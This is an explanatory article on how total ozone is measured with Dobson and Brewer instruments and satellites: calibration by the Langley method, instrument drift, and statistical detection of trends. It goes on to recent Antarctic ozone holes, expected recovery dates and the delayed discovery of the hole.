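*N* = log(*I*₀/*I*₀′) − log(*I*/*I*′) = (α − α′)*X*μ + (β − β′)*m*(*p*/*p*₀) + (δ − δ′) sec *Z*

The dial gives log(*I*/*I*′), calibration gives log(*I*₀/*I*₀′), and laboratory measurements give α. The known behaviour of air gives β. The two remaining unknowns are the amount of ozone, *X*, and the haze term, which nobody has a satisfactory way of measuring on an ordinary day.

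Observers get rid of it with a second pair of wavelengths, called D, at about 317.5 and 339.9 nanometres. Both D wavelengths are longer than their counterparts in A, and ozone affects the ratio between them only about a fifth as much. The gap between the wavelengths is nearly the same in both pairs, though, so haze changes both ratios by nearly the same amount. When observers subtract *N* for the D pair from *N* for the A pair, the haze almost disappears and most of the ozone effect remains. The handbook gives these coefficients:

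| Wavelengths | Ozone absorption, α − α′ | Scattering by air, β − β′ |
|---|---|---|
| A pair | 1.806 | 0.114 |
| D pair | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| A minus D | 1.432 | 0.010 |

Most of the scattering by air molecules cancels as well. Solving for the ozone gives the working formula of the network:

*X* = (*N*_A − *N*_D) / (1.432μ) − 0.007 *mp*/(μ*p*₀)

Komhyr, in *Reevaluation of Instrument Constants*, prints a real reading that can go into it. On 3 April 1987 at Bismarck, North Dakota, *N*_A was 0.968, *N*_D was 0.319 and μ was 1.339. The fraction *mp*/(μ*p*₀) is close to 1, so

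*X* = 0.649 / (1.432 × 1.339) − 0.007 ≈ 0.331 cm

That is a layer 3.31 millimetres thick, or 331 DU.

If the observers had ignored haze in this reading, they would have calculated 337 DU from the A pair alone and 359 DU from the D pair alone. A haze that added 0.014 to each *N* would explain both excesses, and subtracting one pair from the other removes it. A small calibration error could have a similar effect, so haze may not be the whole explanation. The error is larger for the D pair because its ozone signal is much weaker, so the same change in *N* corresponds to much more ozone.

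The sun moves while the observer works, so the handbook recommends measuring in the order A, D, A, D, A. The A and D readings then have the same average time.

When it is cloudy, observers point the instrument at the sky overhead and convert the reading using a statistical relationship, derived by measuring the sun and the sky in quick succession on suitable days. At Moosonee in Canada, between 1957 and 1959, 95% of readings from a clear sky came within 3% of the direct sun measurement, compared with 76% of readings from a cloudy sky. In the polar night, observers can use the moon instead of the sun.

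The subtraction does not remove the effect of other gases that absorb at the same wavelengths. Sulphur dioxide from burning coal is one such gas, and it raises the ozone reading. If a city cleans up its air over twenty years, its Dobson record can show a loss of ozone that did not happen in the stratosphere. Komhyr and Evans warn of such false trends and cite a study of the record from Uccle in Belgium.

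### The Langley method

The formula includes log(*I*₀/*I*₀′), the logarithm of the ratio of the two wavelengths' intensities above the atmosphere, where no observer can take the instrument. Each instrument needs its own value for this term, known as the extraterrestrial constant, because the dial gives the ratio only up to a constant that differs between instruments.

Observers on the ground use the Langley method to find the value log(*I*/*I*′) would have above the atmosphere. They measure the sun repeatedly over half a day, while the relative path of its light through the atmosphere, μ, gets shorter or longer. If the ozone overhead stays the same, log(*I*/*I*′) changes in a straight line with μ. They plot the readings against μ and extend the line back to μ = 0, where the sunlight would have passed through no air. The shortest path they can observe is μ = 1, so the part of the line from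 there to μ = 0 is always an extrapolation.

Suppose that the combined reading for the A and D pairs is −0.50 when μ is 1.5 and −0.88 when μ is 2.5. The line falls by 0.38 for each unit of μ, so at zero it stands at

−0.50 + 1.5 × 0.38 = 0.07

With 0.07 as the constant, *N*_A − *N*_D at the first reading is 0.07 + 0.50 = 0.57, which gives about 260 DU.

The method assumes that ozone stays steady throughout the morning's measurements. If there had been 1% more ozone while the sun was low, the line would have been a little steeper and the constant would have come out at 0.084. Every later measurement at μ = 1.5 would then be about 2.5% too high. One morning is therefore not enough, but weather changes the ozone in either direction, so its effects tend to cancel over many days.

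A wrong constant leaves a pattern observers can recognise. In an example from NOAA, instrument No. 72 at Sterling, Virginia, measured 21 to 27 DU less ozone near noon than when the sun was low, on each of five days in the spring of 1962. Real ozone does not dip at noon every day. The ozone calculation divides *N* by μ, so an error in *N* causes the largest ozone error when the sun is high and μ is small. From the size of the dip, the staff calculated that they had to raise *N*_A by 0.08. Before the correction, the A pair's ozone reading would have been about 45 DU too low with the sun directly overhead.

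NOAA calibrates the world's reference instrument in this way at Mauna Loa, the same observatory that measures carbon dioxide. According to NOAA's *Keeping up the standard* (2021), it chose the site because ozone is steadier in the tropics than elsewhere and the observatory stands above most of the haze and pollution. Even there, the staff observe for about two months and use only the clear days with stable ozone. In 2021 they worked from 12 July to the end of August.

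### From No. 83 to the stations

The reference instrument, Dobson No. 83, became the American standard in 1962 and the WMO's world standard in 1980. Its calibration constant was at first determined at Sterling, and since 1972 it has been determined at Mauna Loa. *Dobson Spectrophotometer 83* (Komhyr, Grass and Leonard, 1989) reports that nearly all of the roughly 90 Dobson instruments then in the network had been compared with No. 83 several times, either directly or through another instrument.

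In 1977 the WMO named a set of secondary standards, in countries from Australia to the Soviet Union, to spare most stations the journey to NOAA's laboratory in Boulder. There are now five regional calibration centres below the world centre, according to NDACC's *Dobson and Brewer Spectrophotometers*, a guide from an international network of atmospheric research stations. NOAA's *Total Ozone* and the two manuals give these intervals:

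| Instrument | What staff compare it with | How often |
|---|---|---|
| No. 83 | The sun, by the Langley method at Mauna Loa | Every two years |
| Regional standards | No. 83 | About every four years |
| Station instruments | A regional standard | Every four or five years |
| Station instruments | Lamps at the station | Every month |

To compare the two instruments, the staff wheel them next to each other and measure the sun with both as it rises or sinks. They then correct the station's tables until the results agree.

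Between comparisons, observers check the instrument with lamps. A mercury lamp shines at known wavelengths and shows whether the slits still pick out the right ones. A standard lamp run at a fixed voltage should give the same dial reading every month. Standard lamps also age, so each station should keep at least three. Observers use one for the monthly test, use another occasionally to check the first, and keep the third in reserve.

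The monthly lamp tests do not detect all of an instrument's drift. Komhyr describes the Bismarck instrument, No. 33, between successive comparisons with No. 83 in April 1986 and May 1988. By the second comparison, its *N*_A − *N*_D was 0.012 too low, even after the lamp corrections. At the sun's height in the example above, that is an error of 6 DU, or nearly 2%. Without the comparison, the error would have looked like a loss of ozone over two years, when real changes over a whole decade are only a few per cent. The lamp readings had shifted steadily over the period, so Komhyr spread the correction evenly over it.

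NDACC expects a well-maintained Dobson to agree with the standard to within 1% when it arrives for a comparison, and recommends recalculating the station's data if it does not. The difference on arrival shows how wrong the station's published measurements had become. When CMDL, the NOAA laboratory then in charge of the network, calibrated 27 Dobsons in 1998 and 1999, its staff recorded each instrument's difference from the standard before repairing or adjusting it.

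An error in No. 83 would pass down to every station. Komhyr and colleagues reviewed its Langley calibrations and lamp tests and concluded that its measurements had stayed consistent to within ±0.5% over 25 years, which is 1.5 DU in a column of 300 DU. Elsewhere, Komhyr gives a more cautious figure of better than ±1% since 1962. He also reports that a computing error spoiled the calibration scale of June 1972, and that NOAA's second standard, No. 65, began to diverge from No. 83 in 1992, until its ozone values were 1% higher. He did not yet know why No. 65 had diverged.

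The absolute amount of ozone is less certain than these figures suggest. Komhyr and colleagues estimated in 1989 that errors in the absorption coefficients made No. 83's values at Mauna Loa about 2.4% too low. Stations everywhere adopted new coefficients in 1992, but according to Komhyr these lowered the values by a further 2.6%, so the experts had not agreed on the direction of the error. With the old coefficients, Komhyr calculated 341 DU for the Bismarck reading instead of 331. As with the carbon dioxide scale, such an error matters little for a trend as long as everyone applies the same coefficients to the whole record.

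### The data centre and the Brewer

The stations send their results to the World Ozone and Ultraviolet Radiation Data Centre in Toronto, which the Canadian weather service runs. The centre opened in 1960 as the World Ozone Data Centre, and it took on the job of converting the measurements from before 1992 to the new coefficients. NDACC also asks its stations to deposit their calibration reports and to give recalculated data a new version number with a description of what changed.

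For some measurements the centre also needs the original readings. In 1929 Paul Götz, who founded the ozone record at Arosa, discovered that light from the sky overhead changes in a characteristic way around sunrise and sunset, and that observers can use this change to estimate how much ozone there is at different heights. The calculation is complicated and scientists keep improving it, so the centre stores the readings and can recalculate all the old estimates whenever the method changes.

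Since 1982 many stations have also used the Brewer spectrophotometer, a newer instrument that works largely unattended. Like the Dobson, it compares ultraviolet wavelengths, but it measures the light at several of them directly, without a wedge. Its reference is a set of three Brewers in Toronto, so when their readings differ, the staff can usually tell which one has changed.

A station that replaced its Dobson with a Brewer without first running the two together would risk a level shift in its record. At Toronto, observers began routine Brewer measurements in February 1983, next to a well-maintained Dobson. *Intercomparison of total ozone measured by the Brewer and Dobson spectrophotometers* uses the overlap to derive a formula that converts Brewer values into the values a Dobson would have given. The two types also provide a check on each other, but not a completely independent one, because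 staff calibrate the Toronto Brewers at Mauna Loa as well. Both types have also long relied on the same laboratory measurements of how ozone absorbs light.

### The satellite that drifted

In 1978 NASA launched Nimbus 7, a satellite with two ozone instruments, the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) and the Solar Backscatter Ultraviolet instrument (SBUV). They covered nearly the whole globe, including the oceans, where there are hardly any Dobson stations, but they could not be brought back for a side-by-side comparison with Dobson instrument No. 83.

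*Long-term changes in the total ozone mapping spectrometer* (1991), by NASA and NOAA scientists, compares TOMS satellite measurements of ozone over Mauna Loa with measurements taken there at the same times by Dobson No. 83, in eight summers between 1979 and 1989. The difference between the two stayed constant until about 1983. The satellite's values had fallen by 3% relative to No. 83 by 1986, and by almost 7% by 1989. SBUV showed the same drift.

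The scientists thought the most likely cause was the plate that scattered sunlight into the instruments. The satellite measured ultraviolet light from the Earth and compared it with the sunlight from this plate. The plate deteriorated in orbit, more at some wavelengths than at others. If it darkened most at short wavelengths, sunlight would have appeared too weak there and the Earth too bright by comparison, as though less ozone had absorbed the light. TOMS and SBUV shared the plate, so their readings agreed even though both were wrong.

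An analyst with only the satellite data would have found a worldwide loss of almost 7% in ten years, or about 20 DU, even if the ozone layer had not changed. The loss would have looked believable because it seemed to speed up as CFCs accumulated. According to *USA Dobson spectrophotometer total ozone measurements program* (Komhyr, 1993), estimating an ozone trend to within 1% per decade requires data of the highest quality, and the satellite drift was about seven times that large.

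This was not a hypothetical danger. Staehelin and colleagues recount that the first analysis of the TOMS data did show a rapid decline at middle latitudes, and that the Dobson stations did not confirm it. The disagreement led to the report of the International Ozone Trends Panel in 1988, which concluded that the TOMS data were not yet reliable enough for trends. (The software's treatment of very low values over Antarctica was a separate problem.)

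The evidence suggests that TOMS drifted downwards, rather than No. 83 upwards. The scientists also compared TOMS with 39 Dobson stations around the world for 1979 to 1987 and found a similar pattern. This comparison gives only limited support, because the station instruments were calibrated from No. 83 and could have shared its errors. The Langley calibrations are better evidence, because they compare No. 83 with the sun and do not depend on any other ozone instrument. The most convincing evidence is that the drift relative to No. 83 almost disappeared when NASA corrected the satellite data by an internal method, which used additional wavelengths and did not adjust the data to the ground stations.

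The comparison with the satellite also revealed sudden jumps in many Dobson records, which the Trends Panel attributed to poor calibration. A satellite that drifts slowly can still be steady from one month to the next, and it passes over every station, so a jump at only one of them points to that station's instrument. No. 83 was good at revealing slow drift in a satellite, which the satellite's own data could not show.

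Rumen Bojkov, the secretary of the International Ozone Commission, used the satellite to correct station data and published the provisional revisions. Komhyr, however, insists that Dobson data must be kept independent of satellite data. If scientists adjust a station to the satellite and then use that station to test the satellite, agreement between them proves very little.

### A century at Arosa and Davos

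The Arosa record was especially useful to the Trends Panel because it was long and, according to Staehelin and colleagues, was the only Dobson series the panel could use without corrections.

The Arosa ozone record grew out of medical research. Doctors in the Swiss Alps thought that the mountain climate helped tuberculosis patients recover, though nobody ever showed that it cured the disease better than any other climate. Arosa's tourist association paid Götz, who had himself been a patient in nearby Davos, to study the local sunlight. He also measured ozone, because it determines how much ultraviolet light gets through. The record began on 23 July 1926, according to the Swiss Academy of Sciences' web page *Ozone*, and scientists celebrated its centenary with a symposium in July 2026.

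For almost 40 of those years, CFCs and similar gases hardly affected the stratosphere. They then built up for about 25 years and are now slowly declining. Most other ground-based records start in 1957 or later, and satellites have provided regular daily measurements only since 1978. The damage had begun by then, so the satellite record doesn't include an undisturbed period for comparison.

The early decades also show how much ozone can vary without CFCs. At Arosa it reached record highs in the early 1940s. Later studies traced these to a very large El Niño, which strengthened the high-altitude winds that carry ozone from the tropics towards the poles. If Götz had started measuring in 1941, his first values would have been exceptionally high, and the return to normal would have looked like a serious loss of ozone, decades before CFCs could have caused one.

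For the panel's report, Neil Harris, then a doctoral student, tested in two ways whether the more recent decline was real. He compared the earlier and later halves of the records, using data back to 1957. He also fitted a statistical model with a separate trend for each month and a decline that began in 1970. Both tests pointed to a significant loss in winter at northern middle latitudes, whichever year the data started. Harris then repeated the analysis with Arosa data from a different pair of wavelengths, which go back to 1931, and found a similar decline. The loss was real, though much smaller than the satellite data had indicated.

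The early data are not as good as the modern ones. The first instrument at Arosa recorded the light on photographic plates, and observers adopted the combination of A and D pairs only in 1957–58, so haze affected earlier measurements more. Instrument No. 15 supplied most of the record from 1949 to 1992, but an expert who inspected it after its retirement found that its optics had been misaligned. It had run alongside No. 101, which had been compared twice with the world standard, and Swiss scientists used the overlap to adjust the old measurements to the scale of No. 83. The panel's confidence in the series may still have been justified, because Hans-Ulrich Dütsch, who ran the station from the 1960s, had recalculated the instrument's constants every year with a version of the Langley method. That could have compensated for much of the misalignment.

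The recent move from Arosa to Davos posed a different problem. PMOD/WRC notes that the sites are 13 kilometres apart and that Davos is 260 metres lower, so an instrument there has slightly more air, and therefore slightly more ozone, above it. In *Setting the path for evaluating ozone recovery in the Alps*, Cabello, Gröbner and colleagues (2026) used the years of overlap to calculate a constant factor between the sites. The factor matches the ozone expected in the extra air, which is reassuring because a factor that only made the two series fit could have been hiding an instrument fault.

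Cabello and colleagues have since combined the measurements of three Dobsons and three Brewers into one series for 1990 to 2024. They hope to use it to detect the recovery of the ozone layer, which has been hard to see at Arosa. Ozone over a place like Arosa can change by up to 20% from one day to the next, and even the annual averages vary a good deal. The lowest values there occurred in the early 1990s, when the eruption of Mount Pinatubo had added to the effect of CFCs. Staehelin and colleagues examined the record in 2018, more than 20 years after ozone-depleting substances had peaked, and still found only indistinct signs of a turnaround.

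## How long a record must be before a trend can be trusted

Even a well-calibrated instrument cannot show a slow trend quickly. Ozone varies far more from month to month than it recovers in a year, which is why the signs of a turnaround at Arosa were still indistinct in 2018. Detection time is the length of record needed to distinguish a trend of a given size from this variation with a stated probability. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) gives a formula for detection time, which observers can use to plan a station before it takes its first reading.

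### The formula and its terms

Weatherhead and colleagues treat a monthly record as the sum of a constant level, a seasonal cycle, a straight-line trend and noise, which is whatever the other three leave over. The detection time in years is then approximately

*n* = [(3.3 × σ / ω) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, or roughly how far a typical month lies from the value that the season and the trend would lead one to expect. ω is the size of the trend per year, in the same unit as the noise. φ is the correlation between the noise in one month and the noise in the next. It is 0 if an unusually high month has no bearing on the month after it, and close to 1 if high months nearly always follow one another.

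The number 3.3 comes from the test for whether a trend is real. An analyst fits a straight line to the record and accepts the trend if the slope is more than two standard errors from zero. Noise alone passes this test about 5% of the time. But a real trend of exactly two standard errors would pass only half the time, because the fitted slope is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To pass nine times out of ten, the true trend has to be 1.3 standard errors larger, or 3.3 in all. An analyst who wants more than a 90% chance of detecting a real trend has to use a larger number, and so needs a longer record.

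The power of two-thirds comes from how quickly the standard error shrinks as the record grows. A longer record contains more readings and also gives the trend more time to add up, so the standard error of the slope is σ/*n*^(3/2) if the noise is uncorrelated. Doubling the noise therefore makes the wait about 1.6 times as long.

Correlation between successive months lengthens the record needed to detect a trend, because runs of high or low months look like short trends. Weatherhead and colleagues consider a record with 10% noise and a trend of 5% a decade. Detecting the trend takes 16.3 years if the months are independent and 23.4 years if the correlation (φ) is 0.5. An analyst who ignored the correlation would expect to detect the trend seven years too early, and might also report a significant trend where there was none.

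### Why ozone takes decades and carbon dioxide a few years

Suppose that an ozone record has noise of 3% and a φ of 0.1, and that ozone is falling by 0.1% a year. The detection time is

[(3.3 × 3 / 0.1) × √(1.1 / 0.9)]^(2/3) = (99 × 1.106)^(2/3) ≈ 22.9 years

If ozone fell by 1% a year instead, the result would be

(9.9 × 1.106)^(2/3) ≈ 4.9 years

In the early 1980s, scientists expected CFCs to thin the ozone layer by roughly 1% a decade. An observer who started measuring in 1980 with a perfect instrument would have had to wait until about 2003, 16 years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, for a 90% chance of detecting that decline. Older records, such as those from 1957, helped establish the normal ozone level and the size of the noise, but measurements taken before the decline began could not show it.

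Calibration errors, which exceeded 1% in some Dobson instruments, made the task even harder. Combining data from many stations reduces the noise from local weather, but not an error they all share.

The detection time is uncertain because observers have to estimate σ and φ from data. They can estimate σ fairly well from a few years of data, but φ takes much longer. For the ozone station at Tateno in Japan, with noise of 3.1%, a φ of 0.32 and a trend of 0.3% a year, the formula gives a detection time of about 14 years. If observers had estimated φ from two years of data, the 95% range would be 9 to 20 years. With five years of data, it would be 11 to 17 years.

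The length of record needed also depends on location. Weatherhead and colleagues examined ultraviolet measurements from 14 American stations and calculated how long each would need to detect the increase expected at its latitude from past ozone losses. Detroit would need 26 years. Mauna Loa, the best site in the world for measuring carbon dioxide, would need 97, the longest of the 14. The noise was about the same at both, but the expected trend was 3.2% a decade in Detroit and only 0.6% at Mauna Loa.

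Carbon dioxide was much easier. It rose by about 0.8 ppm a year in the 1960s, or 0.25% of the amount in the air, which is only two and a half times the rate in the slow ozone example. What made the difference was the noise. Suppose that monthly values at Mauna Loa, once analysts have removed the seasonal cycle, typically lie 0.3 ppm from the trend. That is about 0.1%, compared with 3% for ozone. Even with a very high φ of 0.9, the detection time is

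[(3.3 × 0.3 / 0.8) × √(1.9 / 0.1)]^(2/3) ≈ 3.1 years

Keeling reported the rise after about two years, which was a little early by this standard, but he had several stations that agreed.

### What a change of instrument costs

A level shift lengthens the wait if nobody knows how large it is. The analyst then has to estimate the step and the trend from the same data, and the two are easy to confuse, since a rising trend and an upward step both make the later values higher than the earlier ones. If τ is the fraction of the record that comes before the shift, the detection time increases by a factor of about

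1 / [1 − 3τ(1 − τ)]^(1/3)

A shift lengthens the required record most when it comes halfway through, where τ is 0.5 and the factor is 1.59. The 23 years in the slow ozone example then become 36. A shift a quarter or three-quarters of the way through would make the requirement 30 years, and one very near the beginning or end would add little, because almost the whole record would still be on one side of it.

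Ignoring the shift is worse than having to estimate it. Without correlation, a step of size δ adds a false trend of 6δτ(1 − τ)/*n* per year. If a new instrument lowered the readings by 1% halfway through a 20-year ozone record, the analyst would find a loss of 0.75% a decade even though the ozone layer had not changed. Scientists in the 1980s were looking for a loss of 1% a decade.

Observers can avoid most of the delay by running the old and new instruments together. In a ten-year record with a φ of 0.5, an unknown step in the middle makes the standard error of the trend 1.8 times as large as it would be without a step. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that a good independent estimate of the step, for example from side-by-side measurements, reduces this factor to 1.2. The step then lengthens the wait to detect a trend by about an eighth instead of roughly half, which helps justify the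 ten years of overlap planned for Arosa and Davos.

The formula of Weatherhead and colleagues assumes that the noise in each month depends directly on only the month before, so that a disturbance fades within months unless φ is very high. *Naturally Trendy* (Cohn and Lins, 2005), a study of river flow and temperature records, points out that the significance of a trend depends on subjective assumptions of this kind. If nature also produces swings that last for decades, part of such a swing can look like a trend, and the true detection time is longer. Disturbances also aren't always steps, since an instrument may drift gradually and the effect of a volcanic eruption fades over a few years. It is safer to treat the calculated number of years as a minimum.

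### The small hole of 2025 and the large one of 2026

The noise is easiest to see in the Antarctic ozone hole, the area where total column ozone is below 220 DU. The table compares the two most recent holes. The areas for 2025 come from IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) and the figures for 2026 from Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026), both reporting announcements by NASA and NOAA. The lowest ozone value for 2025 comes from *NASA and NOAA Rank the 2025 Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2025).

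| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 18.71 million km² | 25 million km² |
| Largest area on one day | 22.86 million km² (9 September) | 27.1 million km² (18 September) |
| Lowest ozone over the South Pole | 147 DU (6 October) | 105 DU (17 October) |
| Rank by average area | Fifth smallest since 1992 | Seventh largest in 48 years |
| Polar vortex | Weaker than normal in August | Unusually strong and persistent |

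The polar vortex accounts for most of the contrast. Large waves in the lower atmosphere normally travel upwards, disturb the vortex and eventually break it up. In August and September 2026 these waves were especially weak. According to Amy Butler, a NOAA scientist quoted by Infobae, the strongest winds therefore stayed several degrees of latitude away from the pole and enclosed a wider area in which chlorine could destroy ozone. In 2025 the weaker vortex let the stratosphere over Antarctica warm, and the hole began to break up nearly three weeks earlier than usual for the previous decade.

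The rankings depend on the starting year and on what is measured. NASA used to rank the holes from 1979, and on that longer list the 2025 hole was only the 14th smallest of 46, since the holes of the early years were small too. The 2026 hole was very wide but not exceptionally deep. The record low over the South Pole is 92 DU, from October 2006. The European Space Agency's figures, as reported in Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026), lead to a similar conclusion. The area was about 31% above the average of the past two decades, while the severity of the depletion was close to average.

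The ozone hole's average area grew by 6.3 million square kilometres from one year to the next, more than the reduction of 2.6 to 5.2 million that Newman attributes to the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals since 2000.

The detection-time formula gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to see that progress in the yearly areas alone. With one value a year instead of twelve, the standard error is √12 times as large. Newman's estimate corresponds to a decline of 0.1 to 0.2 million square kilometres a year. If the yearly averages typically lie 3 million square kilometres from the trend, roughly as recent ones have, the detection time is between 31 and 49 years. Counting from 2000, the decline would become clear between 2031 and 2049.

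### Telling recovery from weather

Scientists can shorten this wait by using more of the data than the hole's yearly area, for example by looking at September instead of the whole season. The hole opens in September, when sunlight returns, and the speed of ozone loss then depends strongly on the amount of chlorine. By October, chlorine has destroyed nearly all the ozone in part of the lower stratosphere, so slightly less chlorine makes little difference to the final depth there, and much of the remaining variation depends on the weather. With less chlorine, ozone takes longer to reach its minimum, so the treaty's effect should appear first as slower ozone loss in September.

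In 2016 a team led by Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that the September ozone hole had shrunk by about 4.5 million square kilometres since 2000. The uncertainty was 4.1 million, so the change in area alone was only just enough to rule out chance. The team also found that the amount of ozone in September had increased, at the heights their model predicted. In the model, the fall in chlorine accounted for more than half of the shrinkage.

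This is why WMO treats a later onset as a sign of recovery. The 2024 hole fitted this pattern, with slow depletion through September and a peak deficit of 46.1 million tons, according to The Optimist Daily. WMO reports that depletion in 2025 was already fastest at the start of September, which does not fit the pattern, but one September is weak evidence for or against recovery.

The fingerprint method goes further and uses a whole pattern of changes. Solomon, Peidong Wang and other scientists applied it to ozone in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. They ran climate models many times with declining ozone-depleting substances and recorded how ozone changed in each month and at each height. The pattern common to the runs was the fingerprint. They then used simulations to estimate how often natural variability alone would produce a similar pattern, and looked for the fingerprint in satellite measurements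 from 2005 onwards. The match was strongest in the data up to 2018, and they concluded with 95% confidence that the recovery was mainly due to the decline in ozone-depleting substances.

A fingerprint can emerge sooner than a trend in the total area because weather is unlikely to raise ozone in exactly the right months and at the right heights. It also helps identify the cause of the change, which the detection-time formula does not. But the 95% figure depends on the models. If the real atmosphere varies more than the simulated one, a chance match is more likely than calculated.

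Other studies compare the measured amounts directly with simulations. Steinbrecht (2026), in *State of the Climate in 2025*, plots ozone in several regions against the range of results from a large international set of models. Shifting all the series to the same average over a reference period removes constant differences between instruments.

### Eruptions, smoke and the holes of 2020 to 2023

In *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026), Suzanne Paulson, an atmospheric scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, says that the hole has healed more slowly than scientists predicted and that "we haven't really seen major improvements." She also warns that very little can be learned from any one year. Her scepticism is compatible with the fingerprint result, since a change can be statistically clear and still small.

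The large holes that began appearing in 2020 led to a stronger objection. In 2023 Hannah Kessenich and colleagues at the University of Otago in New Zealand reported that October ozone in the middle stratosphere, at the core of the hole, had fallen by 26% since 2004. They accepted that early spring showed signs of recovery, but argued that conditions later in the season were getting worse. They linked this to changes in the air that sinks into the vortex from above.

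Critics replied that the result depended heavily on the last three years of data, 2020 to 2022, which had other explanations. All three were La Niña years, when the tropical Pacific is cooler than usual and the Antarctic vortex tends to be stronger and colder. Kessenich and colleagues had also left out 2002 and 2019, when unusual warming made the holes very small. Removing two exceptional years at one extreme while keeping three at the other can tilt a trend, especially in a record shorter than twenty years. This criticism of the trend is reasonable, but it does not rule out the change in the sinking air.

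Smoke and volcanic eruptions can also make the ozone hole worse. Volcanic sulphur forms fine droplets in the stratosphere, and chlorine compounds react on their surfaces much as they do on polar clouds. Solomon's team blamed the eruption of Calbuco in Chile for the record October hole of 2015. The Australian bushfires of 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where its particles can activate chlorine at temperatures too warm for polar clouds. In January 2022 the underwater volcano Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai added a large amount of water vapour, which can help clouds to form. These events don't add much chlorine, so a large hole after one of them does not mean that the treaty is failing. They do less damage as the chlorine declines.

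The 2023 ozone hole was smaller than some had feared after that eruption. It reached 26 million square kilometres on 21 September, the 12th largest one-day area since 1979. Xavier quotes Newman calling the hole "very modest" in *Ozone Hole Above Antarctica 12th Largest On Record*.

It would be a mistake to explain away every large ozone hole and count every small one as progress. The 2019 hole is a good test of whether scientists did this. It grew to only 16.4 million square kilometres, the smallest on record, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *Large, deep Antarctic ozone hole to persist into November* (2020). The stratosphere was about 16°C warmer than average, and the vortex winds had dropped from a normal 260 kilometres an hour to about 108. Newman told reporters that the ban on CFCs had not caused the dramatic shrinking, and the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon called the shrinking "just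 a fluke of the weather", as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. A year later the hole was large again, and Newman estimated that it would have been about a million square miles (2.6 million square kilometres) larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. NASA scientists had applied the same reasoning to a small hole that favoured the treaty and to a large one that seemed to count against it.

The objection about smoke is stronger for the future. If a warmer climate makes very large fires common, smoke will become a lasting cause of ozone loss rather than noise that averages out, and models that omit smoke will predict recovery too early.

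### When the ozone layer should be back to normal

Recovery usually means a return to the ozone levels of 1980, before the hole became obvious. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the international assessment of 2022, which found that if governments keep their current policies, ozone should reach those levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world. In 2025, NASA gave the late 2060s for the Antarctic hole. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that researchers expected recovery by the 2070s, which may be the same estimate stated more loosely.

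Ozone-depleting chemicals are declining slowly. Stephen Montzka of NOAA says their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by a third since about 2000, relative to the levels before the ozone hole. He appears to mean that they have fallen a third of the way back to those earlier levels, which is consistent with the much smaller percentage fall in the total amount of chlorine and bromine. The decline is slow partly because old refrigerators, building foam and landfills still release CFCs.

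The recovery dates could also be later because of an exemption in the treaty. Companies may still produce ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of production would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that feedstock emissions are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a delay of about seven years at middle latitudes (range 6 to 11), which would move the date there to around 2073.

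That date is more than thirty years later than WMO's 2040 for the same part of the world, so the two probably refer to different things. The later date seems to mark the return of chlorine and bromine to their 1980 level. Ozone can return to its own 1980 level sooner, because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone. The full version of the next international assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

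## Why the Antarctic ozone hole was reported late

Most scientists first heard of the ozone loss over Antarctica in May 1985, though the decline had begun in the late 1970s. Weather can hide a slow recovery for decades, but it does not explain this delay. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley, a British station on the Atlantic side of Antarctica, was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Observers at several Antarctic stations measured ozone during the decline, and NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite measured it from above.

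NASA's computers flagged the low ozone readings but kept them. The popular story that the computers discarded the readings because the programmers had considered such values impossible is mostly wrong. NASA scientists noticed the readings in the summer of 1984, but then lost months because the ground station they checked had reported false values. The British scientists who could have confirmed the readings still had doubts about their own instrument.

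### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956–57 | British observers begin measuring ozone at Halley |
| Late 1970s | October ozone at Halley starts to fall |
| February 1982 to January 1983 | Shigeru Chubachi records unusually low spring ozone at Syowa, a Japanese station |
| 10 October 1983 | Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey writes to NASA about values of around 200 DU at Halley |
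| 29 November 1983 | A NASA official replies that a colleague now has the letter |
| 1984 | Chubachi presents his results at a conference in Greece |
| June to August 1984 | NASA processes the satellite data for October 1983 and finds very low ozone |
| 2 November 1984 | Shanklin writes a three-page paper for his superiors |
| December 1984 | NASA scientists submit a conference abstract on the low values |
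| 24 December 1984 | The British team submits its paper to *Nature* |
| 16 May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the paper |
| August 1985 | NASA scientists show the first satellite maps of the hole in Prague |
| 7 November 1985 | The *New York Times* prints a satellite image |
| 1986 | NASA scientists publish the satellite trend, and NOAA scientists withdraw the South Pole readings from late 1983 |

Most of the NASA dates come from *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) by Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data at the Goddard Space Flight Center. BAS Club's *marking 40 years since the discovery of the ozone hole* (2025) gives the date of the *Nature* paper. The other British dates come mainly from interviews the scientists gave in 1999, about fifteen years after the events.

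### Why the British team waited

October ozone at Halley was around 300 DU through the 1960s and early 1970s, as the NASA scientist Susan Strahan recalls in Third Pod from the Sun's *Uncovering the Ozone Hole*. In 1983 it dropped below 200 DU for the first time, according to the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*

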